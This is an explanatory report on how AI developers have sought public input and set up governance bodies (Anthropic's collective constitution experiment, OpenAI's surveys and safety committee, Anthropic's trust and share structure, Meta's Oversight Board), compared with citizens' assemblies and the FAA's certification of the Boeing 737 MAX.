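In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to help write the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and those choices shape the finished model. A small group of developers had chosen the principles in Anthropic's existing constitution, and the experiment replaced them with principles from the public.

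For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues used a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not track race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing a new one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

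To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares, which protects a minority from having its objections outvoted. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72. If 95 per cent of the larger group but only 30 per cent of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.285, although the statement might have won a simple majority.

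The cut-off was 0.723, so even the first of those statements would have narrowly missed it. The researchers chose it because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. It also focused more on what a model should do than on what it should avoid.

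### How the two models compared

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
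| Social bias (BBQ test) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A model with a 22-point lead wins roughly 53 per cent of comparisons, so the difference in harmlessness is small, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. Their results table labels this row "harmfulness", but in the text they treat it as harmlessness, with higher scores being better.

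The clearest difference was in bias, measured with the BBQ test, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public's principle on accessibility, but the experiment did not test each principle's effect separately.

On political questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. But when they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

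This is good evidence that a list of principles from the public can change a model's behaviour without making it noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely it followed the principles. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and people often disagree most about those conflicts.

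According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, despite acknowledging how little the two constitutions overlapped. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it described the new principle as encouraging respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in May 2023, when its non-profit arm announced *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a programme of ten $100,000 grants for outside teams to design and test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and external experts picked the winners.

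OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the teams' findings, which were mixed. One team used discussions among Americans to write guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle certain questions, such as those about vaccines. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents, more than 72 per cent of each group supported every guideline. However, many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which would tend to skew results in favour of the company paying for the survey.

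OpenAI then set up its own Collective Alignment team to build public views into its models. The team worked on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the February 2025 edition, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

A larger exercise followed that August. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 possible user requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had written or selected the requests. It then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

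The 80 per cent figure measures how often participants' choices matched one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules. It doesn't show how many people approved of the rules, since OpenAI didn't ask participants to read them. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may have come from that training.

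The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers proposed changes to the Model Spec based on these disagreements and submitted them for internal review. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same adopted change and the same two failures. Neither is a strong source, but they agree on the details. The change made clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", so the change was closer to a clarification than a new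 policy.

The two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have changed more. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards.

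OpenAI was probably right to refuse the first proposal, because a person ranking four answers to one request is not thinking about what happens when a campaign sends that request ten million times. OpenAI made much the same point about its study. But it could have told participants about that danger and asked again. Instead it decided internally and did not check any of its final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to reflect.

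### What the companies did next

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the same OpenAI survey, with about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Participants wrote many of the criteria themselves. For a question on universal basic income, for example, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

The researchers tested these criteria with 982 people, some from the original survey and some new. When the criteria scored one answer above another, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The data can therefore help find where a model's answers differ from what people want, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to change those answers. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's.

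OpenAI's staff still control the rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Members of the public can send feedback, which the company credits with many changes since 2024, but they have no part in the approval. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a research survey, concludes that attempts to make such decisions democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

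Meta gave participants more opportunity to learn about the issues and debate them. In October 2023 it held a community forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, for more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and the organisers polled them before and after. Majorities accepted, for example, chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. In 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies in a Stanford forum on AI agents. Meta's forums were better than a quick survey for finding out what people think after reflection, but they too were advisory.

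### What the companies did not ask

Participants in Anthropic's experiment had no useful way to say that a model with strong hacking abilities should stay off the market. The researchers asked for principles to guide a chatbot's behaviour, and they removed statements that a change to the constitution could not put into effect. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model of the time had no means of reporting anything. They would probably have removed a statement about release dates too.

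This was a sensible rule for an experiment on training. Huang and colleagues warned that their work did not cover public input into governance decisions and could distract from it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's 2023 grants were similarly limited to model behaviour, though the company recognised that other matters, such as AI's economic effects, might benefit from democratic oversight. Bodies such as OpenAI's safety committee decided whether a model was safe enough to release.

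*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes between aligning a model with people's values and giving people collective control over it. Control depends on who takes part, at which stage and on which decisions. The companies settled all of this before they recruited anyone. They chose the question and the sample, and afterwards chose which answers to use. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that in such exercises generally, an organisation can adopt the input it likes and keep control of the agenda.

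The sampling is also a problem for affected organisations. A sample that matches the population by age and income will probably include nobody who maintains a small water utility's pumps. If it did, that person would have one vote in a thousand on questions such as whether a chatbot should be polite, and no opportunity to raise the utility's own problems, such as fifteen-year-old pump controllers. Microsoft AI's consultation on its code of conduct at least covered training and deployment.

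### Can ordinary people judge technical risk?

Companies might reply that the public can judge whether an answer is polite but not whether a model is dangerous. The exercises described above don't settle this, because participants were not asked to assess such dangers. Citizens' assemblies on technical subjects provide better evidence. Organisers choose the members largely by lottery, brief them and let them question experts before they decide.

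In 2017 South Korea's government had to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to cancel them. A commission put the question to 471 citizens, who studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. About a third were undecided at the start. At the end 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction. A smaller majority, 53 per cent, wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so many members judged the two reactors separately from nuclear power in general.

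In 2016, South Australia's government was inclined to support a plan to import and store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. Two-thirds of a citizens' jury of more than 300 people rejected the plan under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The government later dropped the plan.

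Both groups gave reasons, and each decided against the preference of the government that had asked it, though nobody can prove that either judged the risk correctly. The South Australian jurors also raised objections that a purely technical review of the storage site could easily have missed. Members of an assembly have to decide whether the experts' evidence is good enough and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Training in nuclear engineering helps only partly with those judgments, and members can leave it to the experts to calculate the chance of an accident.

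An AI model would be harder for an assembly to judge. The Korean panel could study decades of public records on its subject, whereas an assembly on a new model would depend on recent tests, some of them secret, about which experts disagree. The assembly would also take months, and a developer may plan to release the model in six weeks. Assemblies would therefore be better at setting general rules than at deciding on each model. They could decide, for example, how much warning infrastructure operators should get or what evidence a developer must produce before release.

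It would also need some assurance that the answer would influence the decision. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 brought together 150 citizens, who produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three proposals, and the government weakened others. In early 2021 the members met again and rated the government's response about 3 out of 10 on average. OpenAI did not give its participants a similar chance to judge how it had used their answers.

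## Company boards, trusts and outside evaluators

The public surveys left every decision with the companies' own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up small bodies that are meant to be independent of management and have real power over it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. Neither company reserves a seat on these bodies for deployers, infrastructure operators or the public.

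### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, so shareholders and customers have no vote. The trust agreement may contain further rules, but it was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

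That month the trust's four members were Neil Buddy Shah, its chair and the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was too friendly to it as a trustee. A waiting period of a year or two before trustees could join the company would reduce that incentive.

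### What the trust can do about a release

The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some directors. Its powers grew in stages after 2023, and by 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats. One of the four had been empty since May, as loops pointed out. This left the trust without a working majority, because the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

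Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Releasing a model for customers to use on Anthropic's own service probably does not count as a transfer.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. It would apparently have to do so through the directors it elects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, gives the Class T share no vote on general shareholder matters. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

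Suppose a trustee learned that Anthropic was about to release a model that could break into the water utility's old pump controllers. The trustee could advise the managers to wait and ask the directors to insist on it. If the directors refused, the trust could replace them with people who would order a delay. This power is strong, but using it would be slow and drastic. The trustees would also have to find out about the controllers first, and the published terms give the utility no right to tell them.

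Shareholders may be able to change the arrangement. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. However, when Anthropic set up the trust, it described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

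### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. The listing created a new arrangement of votes.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
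| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The biggest change is the founders' Class F share. Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two directors and holders of preferred shares elected one. Now the founders can choose the directors for the seats that the trust does not control, so the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. The founders also own many Class A shares, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows, and these take their total vote above 50.1 per cent. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

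The trust's power to choose most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both men to the board.

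The founders' special share will eventually expire. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then be the most powerful voter by far.

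This arrangement has some advantages for organisations worried about a release. Investors who want quick profits cannot easily force Anthropic to sell a model before it is ready, and the company warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But protecting the founders from investors also protects them from anyone else who might buy shares to influence the company, such as a pension fund or a group of hospitals.

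### A duty to consider affected people

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the company's public purpose and, in the words of the prospectus, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". The water utility surely belongs to this last group if criminals use Anthropic's model to attack its pumps.

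The utility cannot enforce this duty, however. Under Delaware corporation law, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company affects them. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. JPMorgan could quickly buy that many shares, but the utility would have trouble justifying the purchase to the customers whose water bills paid for it. Even a shareholder with enough shares would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

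Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the company to insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. If the company could not pay for the damages itself, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

In October Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, separate from the trust. Kahn reports that the fund will give money to charities and may directly support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, the stake would be worth $75 billion. The fund will hold Class N shares, according to thezvi, so it will not give the people it helps a vote.

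### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

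The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, had been investigating the plan and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main terms. The committee is part of the foundation and oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can order safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the business's board but may attend its meetings. OpenAI must notify Jennings before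 making significant changes to its governance.

The committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust because it can stop a model without first replacing any directors. It also oversees development, so it could in principle have demanded tighter controls on the tests that led to the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

The public does not know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, saying that the committee's proceedings were confidential. OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026, and Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. OpenAI's managers can also pause training or cancel a launch, so those decisions are not evidence that the committee used its power.

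Some confidentiality can be justified. Managers may speak less frankly to a committee that publishes its disagreements with them, and the details of a dangerous ability should stay private. But the committee could publish the number of releases it delays each year without revealing those details or its discussions with managers. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models could then at least tell whether the committee ever delays a release.

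The conditions give affected organisations no seat on the committee and no right to address it. These organisations can write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected and can hold OpenAI to its promises. But only voters in those states elect them, so a utility in Ohio or an Australian government agency has no electoral influence over them.

### Google's council of 2019

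Google tried a purely advisory body some years earlier. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of AI. They included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. They argued that appointing her amounted to endorsing her views. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already withdrawn from the council. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

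James's defenders could fairly say that a council on the future of AI should include conservatives, who make up a large part of the public. But Google had picked every member itself. No conservative organisation had nominated James, and the people who felt threatened by her views had not nominated anyone either, so Google had to defend each appointment as its own choice. If outside groups had chosen the members, people would still have argued about James, but Google could have answered that filling the seat was not its decision.

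### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020. It decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on its social networks, and Meta must comply with its decisions unless doing so would break the law. Users who have lost an appeal within the company can take their case to the board, which hears a small number of cases and invites public comments on them. This gives users a limited standing that no frontier developer gives to the organisations its models affect.

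Meta funds the board through a trust that it set up with $130 million. This makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by cutting its funding, although Meta still decides from time to time whether to add more money to the trust.

In its best-known case, the board reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but objected that Meta had made it indefinite, a penalty that did not exist in Meta's rules. It gave Meta six months to choose a proper penalty, and Meta set a two-year suspension.

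The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only in individual cases. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, and Meta must reply within 60 days but may refuse. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

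Similar rulings would be hard to apply to the release of a model. Meta can restore a deleted post a month later with little harm done, but a month's delay to a release can cost a developer a great deal of money. A wrong decision to release could also let criminals do damage that no later ruling would undo. Such rulings would be better suited to decisions about early access. If Anthropic turned down a power company's application to its Cyber Verification Program, an outside board could read the file in private and order Anthropic to reconsider. The question would be narrow, and the board could hear many such cases under the same rules.

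### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that each company was to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

An AI company that commissions a safety audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The same is true of financial audits, but American law adds some protections. Independent directors must choose a listed company's auditor, a federal body inspects audit firms, and the auditor's opinion is published with the accounts. A voluntary accord cannot impose duties like these on an AI safety auditor, so much depends on the contract each company writes.

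Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic maintained this commitment in its prospectus but would not slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry did too.

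An evaluator working inside the company would have a large advantage over anyone reviewing a model at release, because the evaluator could follow the model through training and internal use, when the public usually does not know it exists.

Both pledges depend on the developers, who control access and can influence who gets it and what they examine. OpenAI, for example, set narrow limits on METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face breach. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a developer could still decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

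It also matters whom an evaluator may tell. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can break into a water utility's controllers. If evaluators report only to managers, the board may never hear about a problem that would delay a profitable launch. Reporting to the board lets directors act, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would still prevent the evaluator from warning the utility or the controllers' manufacturer. The developer could agree in advance to let evaluators report such dangers to CISA, which could then pass on a warning without revealing anything else about the model.

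### Why an expert is not a representative

Some of the people on these bodies know a good deal about affected organisations. Narasimhan runs a drug company, and the chief executive of Pfizer is one of the founders of the Deployer Council. D'Angelo's company sells access to other developers' models, including OpenAI's, through its product Poe, so he understands the position of a downstream provider. Shah has spent years working with health systems.

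None of these directors represents those groups. Narasimhan's duty as a director is to Anthropic, and he would breach it by using his seat to bargain for drug companies. Other deployers did not choose him and cannot remove him. He does not have to consult them, and if he did, he could not freely tell them about an unreleased model. D'Angelo's interest in Poe is a conflict of interest that OpenAI has to manage, and it does not give him a mandate from other companies that build on OpenAI's models.

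The rules on independence make this harder to fix. Anthropic wants trustees with no financial stake in the company, which is sensible because they may have to stop a profitable release. A deployer's representative would have a stake almost by definition. For example, an airline that schedules its crews with Claude might want the next version quickly and might oppose a safety restriction that interrupted its service.

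Experts may be better than representatives at deciding whether a model is dangerous, because they can weigh the interests of people who would never get a seat and have less reason to put one sector's convenience ahead of another's safety. But they can overlook practical facts that are obvious to the people affected. Nakasone probably knows more about cyber-attacks than anyone at the utility, but he is unlikely to know that the utility can replace its controllers only in winter.

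A developer could keep its independent experts but require them to hear from affected organisations before a major release. The experts would have to ask the water, power and health sectors how long they needed to prepare, and explain in writing if they allowed less time. They would not have to reveal the whole model. For example, they could ask a utility how long it would need to replace its pump controllers without naming the developer or the release date. Small utilities would need a trade body to answer for them, and someone would have to pay that body.

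## Aviation: certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

AI developers largely decide for themselves what their trustees, committees and evaluators may do. American aircraft makers have less freedom, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. Dario Amodei has called for a similar agency for AI. The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult case for this approach, because the FAA approved it in March 2017 and by March 2019 two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

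### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers a design and every aircraft built to it. The FAA first sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For a new version of an old aircraft, it can apply older versions of some rules. The 737 MAX was the twelfth version derived from an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the FAA excused it from parts of a newer rule on how alerts should get pilots' attention.

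If a design has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries.

The manufacturer then has to prove that the design complies, using analysis, simulators and test flights. FAA employees check part of this work, and some of the manufacturer's own employees, known as authorised representatives, check the rest on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did these checks, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. The manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to replace them, but these engineers depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

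A Flight Standardization Board, led by FAA pilots, decides what training pilots need before they fly the new aircraft.

| Stage | Who can be heard | What the FAA owes them |
|---|---|---|
| General design rules | Airlines, unions, manufacturers and passenger groups on advisory committees; anyone through notice-and-comment | It may reject a committee's advice but must answer significant comments |
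| Special conditions | Normally anyone, through a published notice | An answer to significant comments |
| Checks on a particular design | The manufacturer, and any airlines it chooses to consult | Nothing to outsiders |
| Pilot training | Normally anyone, on the board's draft report | Consideration of comments |
| Repairs to aircraft in service | Anyone, before or after the order takes effect | An answer to significant comments |

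The main advisory committee dates from 1991, and its members pay their own costs. One of its working groups helped draft the newer rule on alerts. The FAA then excused the 737 MAX from parts of that rule without asking for public comments, so outsiders could influence the rule but not which aircraft had to follow it.

### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was unusually high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

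MCAS originally activated only at high speed, and only when there were both strong g-forces and a high reading for angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger it repeatedly.

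Boeing did not submit certification documents on these changes to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which summarises an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The information also did not reach everyone involved at the FAA. Staff involved in flight tests had heard about the revision, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not, as Courthouse News reported. FAA officials approved MCAS without clearly understanding how it worked and concentrated on areas they thought riskier, such as the engines and landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

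*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, is the fullest account of what happened inside Boeing. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid closer scrutiny during certification and more pilot training. An authorised representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA.

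Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to one in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found it inexcusable that Boeing kept this result from its customers and the FAA, but acknowledged that no rule required the company to share it.

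Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA's training staff agreed while they believed that MCAS activated only in rare, high-speed conditions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

Airlines did have a chance to ask about training. In 2017 Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, asked whether its pilots should practise in a 737 MAX simulator, and Boeing persuaded it that they didn't need to. Many customers were happy with that answer because simulator time is expensive, so they had little reason to press for more training. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

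### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same thing had happened to the aircraft the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain of that earlier flight did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

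The FAA responded with an emergency order that told pilots how to handle a stabiliser moving on its own but did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. Later that November, angry representatives of the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing managers and pressed for quick action. In December, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

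On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Before the first crash, pilots could comment on training and airlines could question Boeing, but neither knew about the danger. Afterwards, pilots knew enough to object but could not stop the flights, and the public had not seen the FAA's estimate. More information would probably have helped most before the FAA approved the design, when one well-informed pilot could have asked why a single sensor controlled the stabiliser.

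In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the House committee said that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time but had relied on assumptions that later proved wrong. The Democratic staff replied, in effect, that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the rules were flawed. These views are compatible, and together they point to a risk that a developer in a similar process for AI models could pass every required test while leaving out the result that matters most.

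### What the public changed in 2020

The FAA published its proposed repair on 6 August 2020 as a draft of an airworthiness directive, an order that aircraft operators must obey. New software would compare the readings from both sensors and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS would activate only once each time the nose rose too high, and pilots would always be able to overcome it with the control column alone.

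The FAA received about 230 submissions, mostly from individuals, according to its final directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Commenters included relatives of people who died on the Ethiopian flight, pilots' and flight attendants' unions, airlines, passenger groups, Boeing, and the aviation regulators of Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The union that represents air traffic controllers and the FAA's own engineers wanted the repaired cockpit to meet the newer rule on alerts, but the FAA refused.

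Thirty comments addressed the number of sensors. The families and the British pilots' union were among those who wanted at least three. With two, the software can detect that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong, whereas a third would let it ignore the sensor that disagreed with the other two and keep working. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so the software did not need to keep working after a sensor failed.

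Several pilots' unions and Ethiopian Airlines asked for a way to silence the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall. A faulty sensor can set it off falsely, and the noise and shaking distract the crew. The FAA refused because some pilots could not easily reach the circuit breaker that silences it from their seats, and pulling the wrong breaker could create a new danger. Canadian and European regulators considered the same problem and let pilots silence the stick shaker.

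Airlines for America, the airlines' trade group, had more success with a smaller request. It pointed out that a note in the draft conflicted with the FAA's list of equipment that may be out of order at take-off, and the FAA deleted the note.

The FAA said the final directive differed from the draft only "in minor respects". It corrected two checklists and referred to newer repair instructions, but the repair's design stayed the same. The FAA answered the comments in about 20 pages of small type. However, it had already spent more than a year examining Boeing's new software before the public saw the draft, and adding a third sensor would have meant reopening that work.

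Pilots probably had more influence through test sessions. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline pilots with different levels of experience try the new procedures. The regulators concluded that 737 MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator, an expense Boeing had promised its customers they could avoid.

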